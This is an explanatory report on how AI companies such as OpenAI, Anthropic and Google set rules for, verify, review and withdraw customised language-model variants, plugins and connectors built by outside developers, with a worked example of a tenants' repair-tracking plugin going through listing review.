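# How base-model developers govern customised language models built by others

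## What a customised variant is and which controls its maker's supplier keeps

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to answer text with text. Few organisations can pay for that training. Those that do include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Far more people and firms adapt a finished model to a narrower job, such as answering tenants' questions about their leases or finding faults in a company's software. The general-purpose model they start from is the *base model*. The company that trained it and sets the terms for its use is the *base-model developer*. The outside person or company that adapts it is the *customiser*, and the adapted model that the customiser offers to other people is a *variant*.

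A variant carries the base-model developer's technology, and often its name, into uses that the company did not design. Somebody has to decide what customisers may build, review what they have built and deal with variants that go wrong. How much of this the base-model developer can do depends mostly on whose computers hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A *hosted variant* runs on servers belonging to the base-model developer or its cloud partner. A *distributed variant* is one whose weights have been released, so anyone who holds a copy can run it.

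### The chain from base-model developer to user

Two other parties usually stand between the company that trained a model and the person who uses it. One is the cloud host, which owns the computers the model runs on. Anthropic, for instance, sells its Claude models directly and also through Amazon and Google. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon has its account and access keys with Amazon, so Anthropic relies on Amazon for much of what it can learn about the bank and for ending the bank's access. The other party is the customiser, who writes the instructions or supplies the training examples and offers the variant to users.

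When a company's employees use customised variants, the company can add further controls. According to OpenAI's help page *Troubleshooting GPTs*, an administrator of a shared company account, or workspace, can block variants from outside the company, switch off connections to other services, and restrict the internet domains that a variant may contact. These controls protect only the company's own staff.

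The parties also see different things. A custom GPT is OpenAI's no-code variant of ChatGPT, which a customiser builds from instructions, files and optional outside services. Someone who reaches a custom GPT through a public link can chat with it but cannot open its settings, according to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*. The customiser cannot view individual conversations, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. So the user does not know what the instructions contain, the customiser does not know what the variant has told people, and only OpenAI is in a position to compare the two. If the instructions lead to harmful answers, the other parties depend on OpenAI to notice or on a user to report it.

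When a customiser instead builds on the API, the interface through which one company's software calls another's, the assistant is part of the customiser's own website or product. Conversations pass through the customiser's software on their way to the model, so the customiser can normally read them.

### Four ways of customising

The lightest way to customise a model is to write instructions and attach files. *System instructions* are text from the customiser that the model reads before the user's messages. A tenants' association could make a custom GPT whose instructions tell it to answer only questions about renting, use plain language and refer anyone facing eviction to a lawyer. It could also attach the standard lease and the local housing rules. ChatGPT puts the instructions ahead of each new conversation and draws on the files when they seem relevant to a question, which is why OpenAI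 advises customisers to put rules in the instructions and keep the files for reference material. The model's weights don't change, so removing the instructions and files restores the ordinary base model.

A *skill* is a more portable form of the same thing. It is a folder of written instructions and supporting files for teaching an assistant one task. In OpenAI's documentation, the folder has a main file, SKILL.md, and can also hold reference documents, other assets and scripts. If a skill includes scripts, anyone checking it has to review program code as well as prose.

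Connected tools go further by letting a variant act. Most now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking models to outside software. An *MCP server* is a program, usually run by the customiser, that offers tools to a model through this protocol, and a *connector* is the link between an assistant and such a server. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) gives ordering groceries as an example. The grocer's server supplies the assistant with a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs, such as a product and a quantity. When a user asks for the ingredients of a lasagne, the model picks the tool whose description fits and writes a request with those inputs filled in. ChatGPT sends the request to the server, sometimes after asking the user to approve it. The server places the order and returns a result,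 which the model reads before answering. In ChatGPT, OpenAI calls this kind of connector an *app*, which sometimes has its own display inside the chat.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a base model on the customiser's own examples. Unlike adding instructions or tools, it changes the model's weights. In the hosted form, which OpenAI is closing to self-serve customers, the customiser uploads sample requests and the answers it wants. The base-model developer runs the training on its own servers and keeps the resulting weights, and the customiser receives a name that its software uses to call the new model. In 2024 the company Cosine made Genie, an assistant that finds and repairs software bugs, by having GPT-4o fine-tuned this way on examples of software engineers at work, so OpenAI held the weights of the model Cosine was selling.

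A customiser can also fine-tune published weights on machines it owns or rents. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that allows this. The next month, the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version it had trained further to answer questions on subjects that Chinese censorship had kept the original from discussing. DeepSeek took no part in the work and had no opportunity to approve or refuse it.

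Customisers mix these methods freely. For example, a fine-tuned model can run under system instructions and call three outside services. The base-model developer's knowledge of the whole variant is then limited by the part it can see least.

### What the base-model developer can see and do

Set side by side, the four ways leave the base-model developer with very unequal powers.

| How the customiser adapts the model | Can the base-model developer inspect the variant? | Can it change the variant? | Can it watch the variant in use? | Can it stop the variant? |
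|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and files | Yes. They sit on its servers or arrive with each request | Yes, by replacing the model underneath or by demanding edits | Yes, within its agreements on data | Yes |
| Connected tools | In part. It can read the tool descriptions and test the tools, but the program runs elsewhere | Only on its own side: the model, and what it lets the tool do | In part. It sees requests and replies, and nothing of what the service does afterwards | Yes, inside its own assistant. The outside service carries on |
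| Fine-tuning on the base-model developer's servers | Yes, both the examples and the weights, though only tests show how the variant behaves | With difficulty, by filtering around it or training again | Yes, within its agreements on data | Yes |
| Fine-tuning of published weights | Only if the customiser publishes the variant or hands it over | No | No | Not by technical means. Licence terms and requests to hosting sites remain |

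Several of the "yes" cells need qualifying. Where a cloud partner hosts the model, the base-model developer holds some of these powers only through that partner. Inspection also depends on how the variant was customised. A reviewer can read a page of system instructions in a few minutes and form a fair idea of its purpose. A fine-tuned model's weights are just numbers, and the reviewer cannot reliably predict everything the model learned from its training examples, so they have to question the variant and judge its answers.

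Connected tools have the widest gap between what a base-model developer permits and what it can check. When a user connects a new app, OpenAI lists the types of data that may go to the outside company and shows that company's privacy policy. Disconnecting the app ends its access at once, but the outside service keeps any information it has already received. OpenAI says it neither audits nor controls what such services do with that information. It tells users to choose only services they trust, which leaves the judgement to the person who has the least information about the service.

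A base-model developer can change a hosted variant by replacing the model it runs on. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in early 2026, it automatically moved the custom GPTs that used them to the closest newer model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The customisers' instructions stayed the same, but a different model now interpreted them. Such a change lets the developer quickly bring better safeguards to every variant at once. It also means that a customiser's careful tests on the old model no longer describe the product on offer.

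How well a host can monitor a variant in use depends on contracts as much as on technology. Every message to a hosted variant passes through the host's computers, but some business customers have *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which the host does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. The host can still run automatic checks on messages as it processes them, but it cannot read them later.

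### Delisting, revocation and retirement

People use "taking down" a variant to describe measures with quite different effects. *Delisting* removes a variant from the *directory*, the catalogue where users find such products, but may leave it working for those who have its address. *Revocation* ends a customiser's or a variant's access to the model itself. *Retirement* withdraws a model or a whole type of product from everyone, normally with advance notice of the date and without any finding against the customisers who used it.

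OpenAI can restrict a custom GPT from sharing if it may violate the company's policies. The owner can then edit the GPT or appeal, and may still be able to use it privately while the appeal is pending, according to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*. This goes further than delisting, because other people lose access to the GPT, but not as far as revocation, because the owner may keep access. OpenAI also retires its API models in stages. A deprecated model has a shutdown date but still works, and once shut down it no longer accepts requests.

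### From custom GPTs to plugins

OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs, the best-known hosted variants. It introduced them in late 2023 and opened a store for them in January 2024. OpenAI reported at the time that users had already made more than three million (Januschewsky, 2026, *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet*). A few weeks later, the firm Originality.ai counted about 159,000 active ones in the store. The larger figure includes every GPT ever made, even those their makers kept private. Even the smaller number is far more than a team of human reviewers could examine by hand.

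OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs on 11 December 2026 and is moving customisers to *plugins*. A plugin is a package of instructions, tools or both that a user adds to an assistant. THE Journal's *OpenAI Getting Rid of Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026) describes one plugin design for both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whereas custom GPTs worked only inside ChatGPT. Personal accounts, including paid ones, can no longer create or publish custom GPTs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* record that the company also ended their creation in affected Enterprise workspaces on 26 October. It exempted workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services.

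FedRAMP workspaces and Enterprise customers with a deferral have longer, but OpenAI has published two different dates for them. In early November, its page about sharing still gave 11 February 2027. On 7 December, Januschewsky found 28 February 2027 in the company's retirement FAQ, along with a warning that the later date does not cover every workspace and that the notice in the customer's own account takes precedence. The FAQ is more recent, so 28 February is the better date to plan with.

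The migration turns a custom GPT's instructions into a skill inside the new plugin and its files into the plugin's reference files. Its connected apps carry over as apps. ChatGPT uses the last published version, so drafts and unpublished edits do not move. Nor do the customiser's choice of model, the sharing settings, or custom actions, which are links to outside services that the customiser defined by hand. Every new plugin starts out private. Users keep their old conversations but do not automatically get access to the replacement. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, a public GPT made in an affected Enterprise workspace is retired along with that workspace's other GPTs, whichever plan its users are on.

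The loss of custom actions probably affects public GPTs most. A custom GPT could use apps or actions but not both, and using apps could block its publication in the store. A customiser who wanted a public GPT to connect to an outside service therefore had good reason to use actions, and now has to rebuild that connection. If the replacement is an app for the directory, it has to go through OpenAI's app review, whereas a GPT's actions needed little more than a valid privacy policy address and a pass from automatic checks.

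The reset of sharing has a similar effect. Customisers who want a public audience again have to ask for one, which lets OpenAI review variants that it may have allowed years ago under older rules, while abandoned variants are no longer public. It is unclear whether OpenAI planned this. One drawback of the procedure is that OpenAI has not explained what happens to the instructions and files of a GPT that nobody migrates. Januschewsky found no mention of an export or of a deadline for retrieving them, and advises customisers to copy everything beforehand.

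Google is making much the same change, replacing its Gems with skills. Google's *Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps* defines Gems as customised versions of its Gemini assistant. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills as Gems retire*, reports that Gems in personal accounts became read-only on 17 November 2026 and disappear on 17 December. Instructions and supported files turn into draft skills automatically, but some functions, including Google's Deep Research tool, do not carry over. *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a guide for communications staff from Comms With AI, instead gives March 2027 as the start of the retirement. That may be the date for workplace accounts. It would fit with *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills* (McNeal, 2026), which reports from Google's own announcement that Gems lose all support in 2027.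 Google has not confirmed the March date, so for an organisation that depends on Gems, the notice in its own account is the safer guide.

A skill is harder to withdraw from use than a custom GPT, because it is a folder of files that its maker keeps and can offer to several companies. A custom GPT existed only as entries in OpenAI's product, so it was gone once OpenAI removed it. OpenAI already publishes instructions for customisers who want to submit a plugin first made for Claude. It advises them to replace references to Claude with neutral wording such as "the model", and warns that listings and approvals from Anthropic's marketplace do not transfer. Each base-model developer therefore has to examine the same package for itself, and one that rejects or removes a plugin cannot stop it from working in a competitor's assistant.

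## Setting the rules and checking who is building

A base-model developer's control over a variant starts with the contract the customiser accepts when opening an account. This contract gives the developer grounds for later refusing a listing or ending access.

### How the documents fit together

The contract usually consists of several documents that refer to one another. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for example, incorporate its service terms, its sharing and publication policy and its usage policies, so a customer who accepts the *Business Terms* accepts them all. A *usage policy* is the base-model developer's published list of forbidden and conditional uses. It applies even to a customiser who never lists anything in a directory. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also covers people who reach Claude through a cloud host, an authorised reseller or another company's product.

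Companies have put these rules in different documents. Kevin Klyman compared the policies of 30 model makers in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). At the time, Google and Stability AI had standalone policies, Midjourney and Perplexity put their restrictions in their terms of service, and Meta wrote them into the licence for its models. The choice affects who is bound, because terms of service bind people who have an account, while a licence goes with the weights to people who have never dealt with the company.

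Anthropic sets conditions on some uses of Claude in high-risk areas, including law, medicine, credit, housing and employment. A qualified person with authority to change Claude's recommendation must review it before it reaches someone who might rely on it or before anyone uses it to decide that person's case. The customiser must also tell the person affected that AI was involved. Suppose a tenants' association builds its renting assistant on Claude. The assistant can explain what the law says about deposits without meeting these conditions. If it advises a tenant on how to answer her eviction notice, a qualified person must read the advice first, which is hardly possible in a chatbot that replies within seconds.

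OpenAI's rule is looser. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar customisers from offering tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The policies do not define "appropriate", so a customiser could argue that having a lawyer check a sample of answers each week is enough.

Anthropic has also widened its conditions. In 2025 it presented them as requirements for consumer-facing uses, but the current policy, which the website ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, applies them to anyone who uses Claude for such recommendations. For example, a landlord's internal tool for ranking rental applicants now needs the same human review as a public one.

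A customiser who wants a product listed in a directory must also meet the directory's policy. OpenAI has changed how it separates its general rules from its directory rules more than once. In January 2024 it divided its usage policy into rules for everyone, rules for people building on the API or making custom GPTs, and rules for the GPT Store (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). The store rules excluded, for example, GPTs meant for romantic companionship. In October 2025 OpenAI went back to one set of usage policies for all its products. The rules for listed products are now in OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*.

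Under Anthropic's directory terms, a customiser that submits a plugin, skill or MCP server guarantees that it has the necessary rights and that the software complies with the law and Anthropic's policies. The customiser also agrees to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from the software, and to let Anthropic test the software at any time. Anthropic accepts no duty to monitor the software and may remove it at any time, for any reason, without liability. Anthropic can also change the terms without notice, and a customiser accepts the changes by leaving its software listed. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to remove any plugin for any reason without notice.

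Such one-sided terms let a company act on a suspicion it cannot yet prove. But customisers who build a business on a listing have no contractual right to keep it.

### Money, minors and personal data

The two companies forbid mostly the same serious harms, such as weapons development, fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. Their directory rules differ more, and three of those rules affect many ordinary products.

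Neither company's directory normally lists software that moves money. OpenAI bars plugins from carrying out money transfers, cryptocurrency transfers or investment trades. Plugins may sell physical goods, usually by sending the user to the seller's own website to pay, but not subscriptions or other digital products. Anthropic excludes software that transfers financial assets or "executes financial transactions on behalf of users", unless it has agreed otherwise in writing. Read literally, that could cover a grocery connector that pays for an order, so a grocer would be wise to ask before building one. OpenAI makes exceptions too, and its *Terms & policies* list separate terms for financial plugins. These rules only limit what may appear in a directory, so a bank that builds a payment assistant into its own app needs no listing, though the usage policy still applies to it.

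OpenAI requires every listed plugin to be suitable for users aged 13 to 17 and forbids plugins aimed at children under 13. It plans to admit plugins for adults once it has suitable age checks. Anthropic instead applies its age limit to accounts. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, its consumer product is open only to adults, and the company disables accounts that appear to belong to minors. Its directory policy therefore has no separate age rule. A school-software company can still build a product for children on Anthropic's API, but it must follow extra guidelines for products that serve minors.

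Both companies tell customisers to collect only the personal data their software needs. OpenAI also bans plugins from collecting or processing payment-card data, protected health information, government identity numbers, and passwords or other access credentials. Anthropic's directory policy has no such list, but it is stricter about the assistant's own records. Listed software may not extract anything from Claude's memory, chat history or the user's uploaded files, and may not collect surplus conversation data even for its logs. OpenAI's list is easier to enforce than the general rule about need, because a reviewer can see whether a tool asks for a passport number but has to judge whether it needs a particular piece of information, which the customiser knows more about.

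### Verifying the customiser

OpenAI accepts plugins only from verified people and organisations, because a contract is of little use against someone the company cannot identify. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, customisers must complete individual verification to publish under a personal name, or business verification to publish under a company name.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes an identity check in which individuals show a physical government photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation does the same and also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the documents. Anthropic is introducing these checks for a few purposes, including access to certain capabilities. It asks for verified contact details for directory listings, but does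 not state that every listing requires an identity check.

A successful check shows that a real person holds the account and, for a business, that the organisation exists and the person has given its details. The reviewer then has to connect that identity to the product. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires the publisher's name on the listing to match the verified name, and the web pages given in the submission to belong to the same publisher. Honest applicants can fail this test. In *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customiser reported five rejections, the last two partly because of a mismatched name.

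If the plugin uses an MCP server, OpenAI also checks whether the customiser controls the server's internet domain. It gives the customiser a unique string of characters to place at a set address on that domain or an eligible parent domain, then checks that the string is there. Someone without access to a bank's domain could not pass this test for a server on it. OpenAI also will not approve a plugin that is mainly an unofficial connector to someone else's service. Anthropic requires customisers to verify that they own or control every domain and interface their software connects to.

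OpenAI has less to check when a plugin contains only skills. These plugins have no server, so there is no domain to test, and OpenAI makes their website, support, privacy and terms addresses optional. The reviewer may have only the verified name and the package to compare.

Customisers choose the countries in which their OpenAI plugins will be available. They cannot currently submit plugins with MCP servers from OpenAI projects that store data in the European Union, and have to create a project with global storage instead. Anthropic requires listed software to comply with its list of supported countries, and its usage policy forbids anyone from providing Claude to users elsewhere.

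These checks don't show whether a customiser means harm or will be careless, so a properly registered company can still build something harmful. Verification probably helps more after something has gone wrong, because the base-model developer then knows whom to contact or ban, and a banned person cannot return just by opening another email account.

### Resold access

Verification also cannot show who uses an account once its holder has sold access to others. *80,000 relay servers help users in China...* (Markovic, 2026) describes a large trade of this kind, which the security company Team Cymru reported in September 2026. A seller pools accounts with American AI companies and puts a relay server in front of them. Customers receive keys to the relay, which forwards their requests through the pooled accounts. The AI company sees only the relay, so it cannot tell how many people use it or which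 country they are in.

Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and its count later passed 80,000. The relays were spread across hundreds of networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of the first 10,867, so pressuring one host would achieve little. The sellers of the underlying accounts exploit promotional offers and may also use stolen credentials. If the credentials are stolen, even a correct identity record would point to the wrong person. The researchers could measure the traffic but not read it, and their count does not show how many people use the relays or for what.

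Some sellers work quite openly. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of about 30 tenants in a Beijing office building sell access to American models, according to one occupant. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) reports that sellers advertise on ordinary shopping and messaging services and use accounts registered abroad.

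Buyers of unofficial access also cannot be sure which model they are getting. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial access services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. The study tested three of them closely and found that their answers often differed from those of the official services. It also found signs that the seller had substituted another model on some connections. A customiser who builds on such a service may be offering the public a variant of an unknown model, outside the safeguards that the advertised model's developer maintains.

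Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required its prior approval for any service that gives other people direct access to its models. Ordinary applications that use a model for their own features do not need approval. OpenAI once required approval for every application on its API, and the new rule brings that requirement back for one type of customer.

### OpenAI's early approval scheme

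OpenAI (2020) opened its API to a limited group in June 2020, with a "mandatory production review process" for every application before it went live. Reviewers asked who would use the application, how risky and open-ended it was, and how the customiser would deal with misuse. They worried more about an application that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject than about one confined to a narrow task. OpenAI reviewed applications because it could not predict all the uses of its models. It also wanted to limit access to customers and uses it had approved, which it could not do if it published the weights.

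The scheme covered even small projects. Packt's *Going live*, a section of a book on GPT-3, explains that an application counted as live once it served more than five people, including colleagues. A customiser that launched without approval could lose its access key immediately. OpenAI's application form asked for the limits on input and output length, the planned safeguards and a short video of each feature, which had to include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. Applicants could usually expect a reply within two business days.

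OpenAI relaxed the scheme in steps. In November 2021 it abolished the waiting list for the API, citing better safeguards, but still reviewed applications before launch (OpenAI, 2021). *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022), published the following June with Cohere and AI21 Labs, mentioned prior approval, filtering and monitoring as possible ways to enforce usage rules. On 25 October 2022 OpenAI began letting customisers launch as soon as they had submitted a form, without waiting for an answer, provided that they followed its policies and sent an identifier for each end user with their requests. On 9 November it dropped registration altogether.

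OpenAI announced the change publicly on 1 March 2023, so press accounts tend to date it several months late. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* credited improvements in the company's automated monitoring. A spokesperson gave a second reason in TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data...* (2023), saying that reviewers had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps". TechCrunch pointed out that the new system would also let OpenAI take on more customers at a time when it was under pressure to make money.

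### Approving in advance or policing afterwards

The approval rate is weaker evidence than it sounds. Reviewers may have approved nearly everything because nearly everything was harmless. Or the requirement may have deterred bad applicants and led the others to add safeguards before applying, in which case removing it would change who launched applications. Telling which explanation is right would require comparing the harm done by applications launched before and after the change, and OpenAI included no such comparison with its announcement.

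OpenAI's experience of running the scheme provides a better argument for dropping it. A reviewer who sees only a plan can ask only about the misuse that the company already expects. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected or had thought would be rare. It had prepared for political disinformation and malware, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. In a pilot study, one of its precautions, a cap on the length of generated text, had little effect on policy violations.

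Policing afterwards deals with what people actually do, and it can cover far more applications than reviewers could read about. However, some people may be harmed before the company notices. The company also has to see the traffic and know whose it is. The end-user identifiers of 2022 were a sensible way to show whose traffic it was, but they work only if the customiser sends accurate ones, and a reseller has strong reasons not to. Zero data retention and tools that run on outside servers reduce what the company can see.

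Prior approval therefore makes most sense where applicants are few, mistakes are serious or later monitoring would detect little. The current rules roughly follow that pattern. OpenAI reviews national security and law enforcement uses in advance, and Anthropic has application programmes for security and life-science work that its automatic safeguards might otherwise block. Services that pass on model access also fit the pattern, because OpenAI cannot see their users. The resellers in Beijing, however, are unlikely to apply. Most other applications built on the API can launch without anyone at the base-model developer reviewing them first.

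Directories are the main exception, where the base-model developer itself presents the product to its users. OpenAI's submission rules for plugins with MCP servers resemble the old form, since the customiser supplies a video and three examples of requests the plugin should not carry out.

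## Reviewing a submission before it is listed

*Listing review* is the set of checks a submission must pass before it appears in a directory. OpenAI and Anthropic both start with automated checks. OpenAI's review team then tests plugins that include an MCP server, while Anthropic by default lists connectors immediately and examines only some of them more closely.

### Taking a plugin through OpenAI's review

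Repair Diary is an invented plugin for a tenants' association's online service, where members record faults in their flats and what the landlord did about them. Its MCP server offers three tools: `find_repairs` looks up a member's records, `add_repair` creates a record, and `send_letter` emails a complaint to the landlord. It also has a skill that explains how to describe a fault and what to put in the letter. The association has already passed OpenAI's identity check.

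The association first uploads a ZIP file to OpenAI's submission portal. The file contains the skill, the icons, the text of the directory listing and the address of the MCP server. The association keeps the program that runs on the server. OpenAI requires the first upload to include the server's address because customisers cannot currently add a server to a plugin that began with skills alone.

Automated checks then go through the listing and the skill. Every link in the listing has to work. OpenAI discourages single dictionary words as names, so "Repairs" would be a poor choice, and the description may not advertise prices or compare the plugin with a rival. According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, the scan of the skill looks for policy violations and security risks, including sensitive information, requests for unnecessary access and instructions that may conflict with safe behaviour. If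 the skill told the assistant to ask for a member's social security number to find the right records, the scan should flag it, because plugins may not collect government identity numbers. The association would then correct the skill and upload the whole package again. It cannot submit the plugin until the required skill scans have succeeded, though it can leave some other findings for the review team.

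Next the association connects the server, proves that it controls the domain, signs in and waits for OpenAI to scan the tools. The scan copies each tool's name, description, inputs and outputs, and the labels showing whether the tool only reads data or also changes it. Reviewers work from this copy. `add_repair` changes data, so if the server labels it read-only, the association has to correct the label on the server and have the tools scanned again. OpenAI warns customisers that a written explanation does not override a wrong label.

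OpenAI also requires a separate tool for each operation. The association's programmers might have preferred a single tool that passes any command to the database, but a reviewer could not tell whether the model would use it to look up one record or delete all of them.

The association then supplies exactly five positive test cases, in which the plugin should do its job, and three negative ones, in which it should hold back. For each positive case it gives the user's request, the tools the model should call and the result the reviewer should see. For each negative case it describes the proper response and explains why the plugin should not do what the user asks. The eight cases for Repair Diary might look like this:

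| Type | Request | Tools the model should call | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Which of my repairs are still open? | `find_repairs` | A list of open repairs with dates |
| Positive | Record that my boiler stopped working yesterday. | `add_repair` | One new record, shown to the member |
| Positive | Summarise the history of the damp in my bedroom. | `find_repairs` | A summary that adds nothing to the records |
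| Positive | Write to my landlord about the boiler. | `find_repairs`, `send_letter` | A draft, which goes out once the member approves it |
| Positive | What did I report about the lift? | `find_repairs` | A statement that there are no matching records |
| Negative | Pay this month's rent. | None | An explanation that the plugin cannot make payments |
| Negative | Show me my neighbour's repairs. | None | A refusal, because members can see only their own records |
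| Negative | Can I legally stop paying my rent? | None | A suggestion to ask a lawyer |

The reviewer also needs access to the plugin, so the association creates a test account with made-up repairs and enters the password in a form separate from the package. The account must work immediately, without a code sent to somebody's phone, and the association must keep it available for later reviews. It would also be wise to give the imaginary landlord a real test mailbox, so that a reviewer can check `send_letter` without writing to a stranger. Finally, the association records a video of the plugin handling the test cases, confirms that it complies with OpenAI's policies and submits the draft.

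The review team can now sign in, run the test cases and compare the results with the association's predictions. Common reasons for rejection include a test account that does not work, a wrong result in a test case, a label that does not fit the tool, and personal data that the privacy policy does not mention. For example, if `find_repairs` returned the member's internal account number with every record, the association would have to remove the number or, if the tool needed it, disclose it in the policy.

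OpenAI says that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews" at this stage, which does not promise that a person will try every plugin. In OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a forum thread from spring 2026, a customiser whose app had failed its test cases reported finding no sign in the server's logs that anyone had run them. This is weak evidence that nobody tested the app, because the logs may have been incomplete.

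If OpenAI rejects Repair Diary, the association can correct the fault and submit again, or appeal by replying to the rejection email with its reasons for appealing. Customisers in the same thread complained that the emails did not say which tool or test had failed. One had the same app rejected four times, each after a wait of one or two weeks. OpenAI's staff told customisers to reply to the email if they wanted more detail, but for a time the company's email settings blocked those replies. An employee later reported fixing the problem.

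OpenAI gives no estimate of how long a review takes and does not accept requests to speed it up. When a customiser in one forum thread asked whether approval still took 60 to 90 days, an employee called the wait "a huge point of frustration". In another thread, *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, an employee wrote that publication had become much faster after a major infrastructure change, and asked to hear about waits of more than a week. But in *ChatGPT App Review Pending for 6+ Weeks, Is This Normal?*, a customiser reported that an app had been in review since 11 June, more than six weeks earlier. People rarely start a forum thread about a quick approval, so these accounts show that long waits happened but not how common they were.

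After approval, the association chooses when to publish the plugin in the directory. Users can then find it by searching for its name or following a direct link. OpenAI picks a small number of plugins to feature on the directory's main pages or suggest during conversations, based on usefulness and user satisfaction, and customisers cannot apply for this.

A version of Repair Diary that contained only the skill would have a much shorter submission process. OpenAI requires no test cases or video for skill-only plugins, so it relies more on the automated scan. That seems reasonable for a page of advice on writing letters, but a skill can also include scripts.

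### Anthropic's Community and Verified labels

In April 2026 Anthropic described its directory as having one review process for everyone. By July it had two levels of review, and each connector now carries a label showing which level it received.

To submit its server to Anthropic, the association would fill in a ten-step form. Anthropic's portal imports the list of tools and flags any that lack a title or a label. The association would then describe what the connector is for, say whether it handles personal health data and state who owns the service behind it. It would have to confirm that it has run every tool itself and accept seven policy statements, on subjects such as financial transactions and prompt injection (the use of planted text to make a model follow someone else's instructions). Anthropic doesn't ask for a test account at this point. It scans the submission automatically for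 policy compliance and, by default, lists the server as a *Community* connector.

Without a test account, the scan of a connector that requires sign-in probably depends largely on what the server declares about its tools. Anthropic also relies more than OpenAI does on the customiser's own claims. In July, according to its *Connectors directory*, Anthropic did not ask for the technical proof of domain ownership that OpenAI requires.

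The written standard is still detailed, and it applies to both labels. Anthropic rejects any tool that mixes reading with writing. It also rejects tool descriptions that try to direct Claude's behaviour, such as by telling it to fetch instructions from elsewhere or interfering with its use of other tools. The description of `find_repairs` could therefore state that the tool lists a member's recorded repairs, but could not include an instruction to recommend joining the association. Every tool must return a successful response to valid input, and an unexplained "Internal Server Error" counts as a failure.

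Anthropic may then escalate a listing to *Verified* review if its systems flag the connector as highly useful to Claude's users. Customisers cannot apply for this review. Reviewers email to ask for test access if the connector needs it, and they test whether each tool works. For Repair Diary, they would check that `add_repair` creates a record and that `send_letter` sends a letter. A connector that passes gets a check mark beside its name.

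A functional test doesn't show who at the association can read the letters, or whether an intruder could get into the database. Anthropic tells users that verification "isn't a security audit" and that a connector's tools can change after review. This is clearer than its July wording, when it described Verified connectors as reviewed for "security, reliability, and compatibility". A user could easily have taken that to mean Anthropic had looked for weaknesses in the server.

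Choosing connectors for Verified review by usefulness puts reviewers' time where it will benefit the most people, but it can miss dangerous connectors that few people use. One that deletes a company's files might have only a few dozen users and never reach Verified review. Once a user connected it, its tools would still have the same capabilities and access as those of a Verified connector. Anthropic withholds a few features from Community connectors. They cannot display embedded websites inside Claude, and a connector that uses a different server address for each customer must be Verified before it can appear. Mostly, though, users see the label and decide for themselves whether to use a connector.

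Users can also bypass the directory. Anyone with a server's address can add it to Claude as a *Custom* connector, which Anthropic has not reviewed. OpenAI likewise directs customisers who want a server only for private or workspace use to a custom connection, which does not go through public review. Listing review therefore controls which servers the base-model developer shows to the public, but has much less effect on people who already know which server they want to connect.

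### What carries over from mobile app stores

Apple and Google have reviewed other companies' software for much longer than base-model developers have reviewed customised models, and they publish some of the results. According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 (23%). It later approved 387,087 of the rejected submissions. App makers often submit the same app several times, so the 23% is not the share of apps that Apple refused to list.

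Most of the rejections had little to do with danger. Apple attributed 1,354,418 of them to its performance rules, which cover problems such as crashes, unfinished apps and inaccurate descriptions, and 151,159 to its safety rules. A submission can break both kinds of rule, and some fraud falls under other headings, but much of the reviewers' work is clearly ordinary quality control. OpenAI's list of common reasons for rejection suggests that the same is true of plugins. A high rejection rate is therefore poor evidence that a directory is keeping out harmful software.

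Google reports that in 2025 it kept more than 1.75 million policy-violating apps off its Play store and banned over 80,000 accounts that had tried to publish harmful apps. It runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app it publishes and repeats checks after publication. Google does not give the total number of submissions alongside these figures, so readers cannot use them to calculate a rejection rate to compare with Apple's.

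Both companies combine software with human reviewers, an arrangement that also works well for plugins. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) describes using AI to find similar apps, detect malicious patterns and flag suspicious changes in updates, so that people can concentrate on the harder cases. Google offers app makers checks that catch common faults, such as a broken privacy policy link, before submission. OpenAI's portal similarly shows customisers the automated findings first.

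Approval also does not guarantee how software will behave later. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and then changed to commit fraud. It rejected over 22,000 other submissions for hidden or undocumented features.

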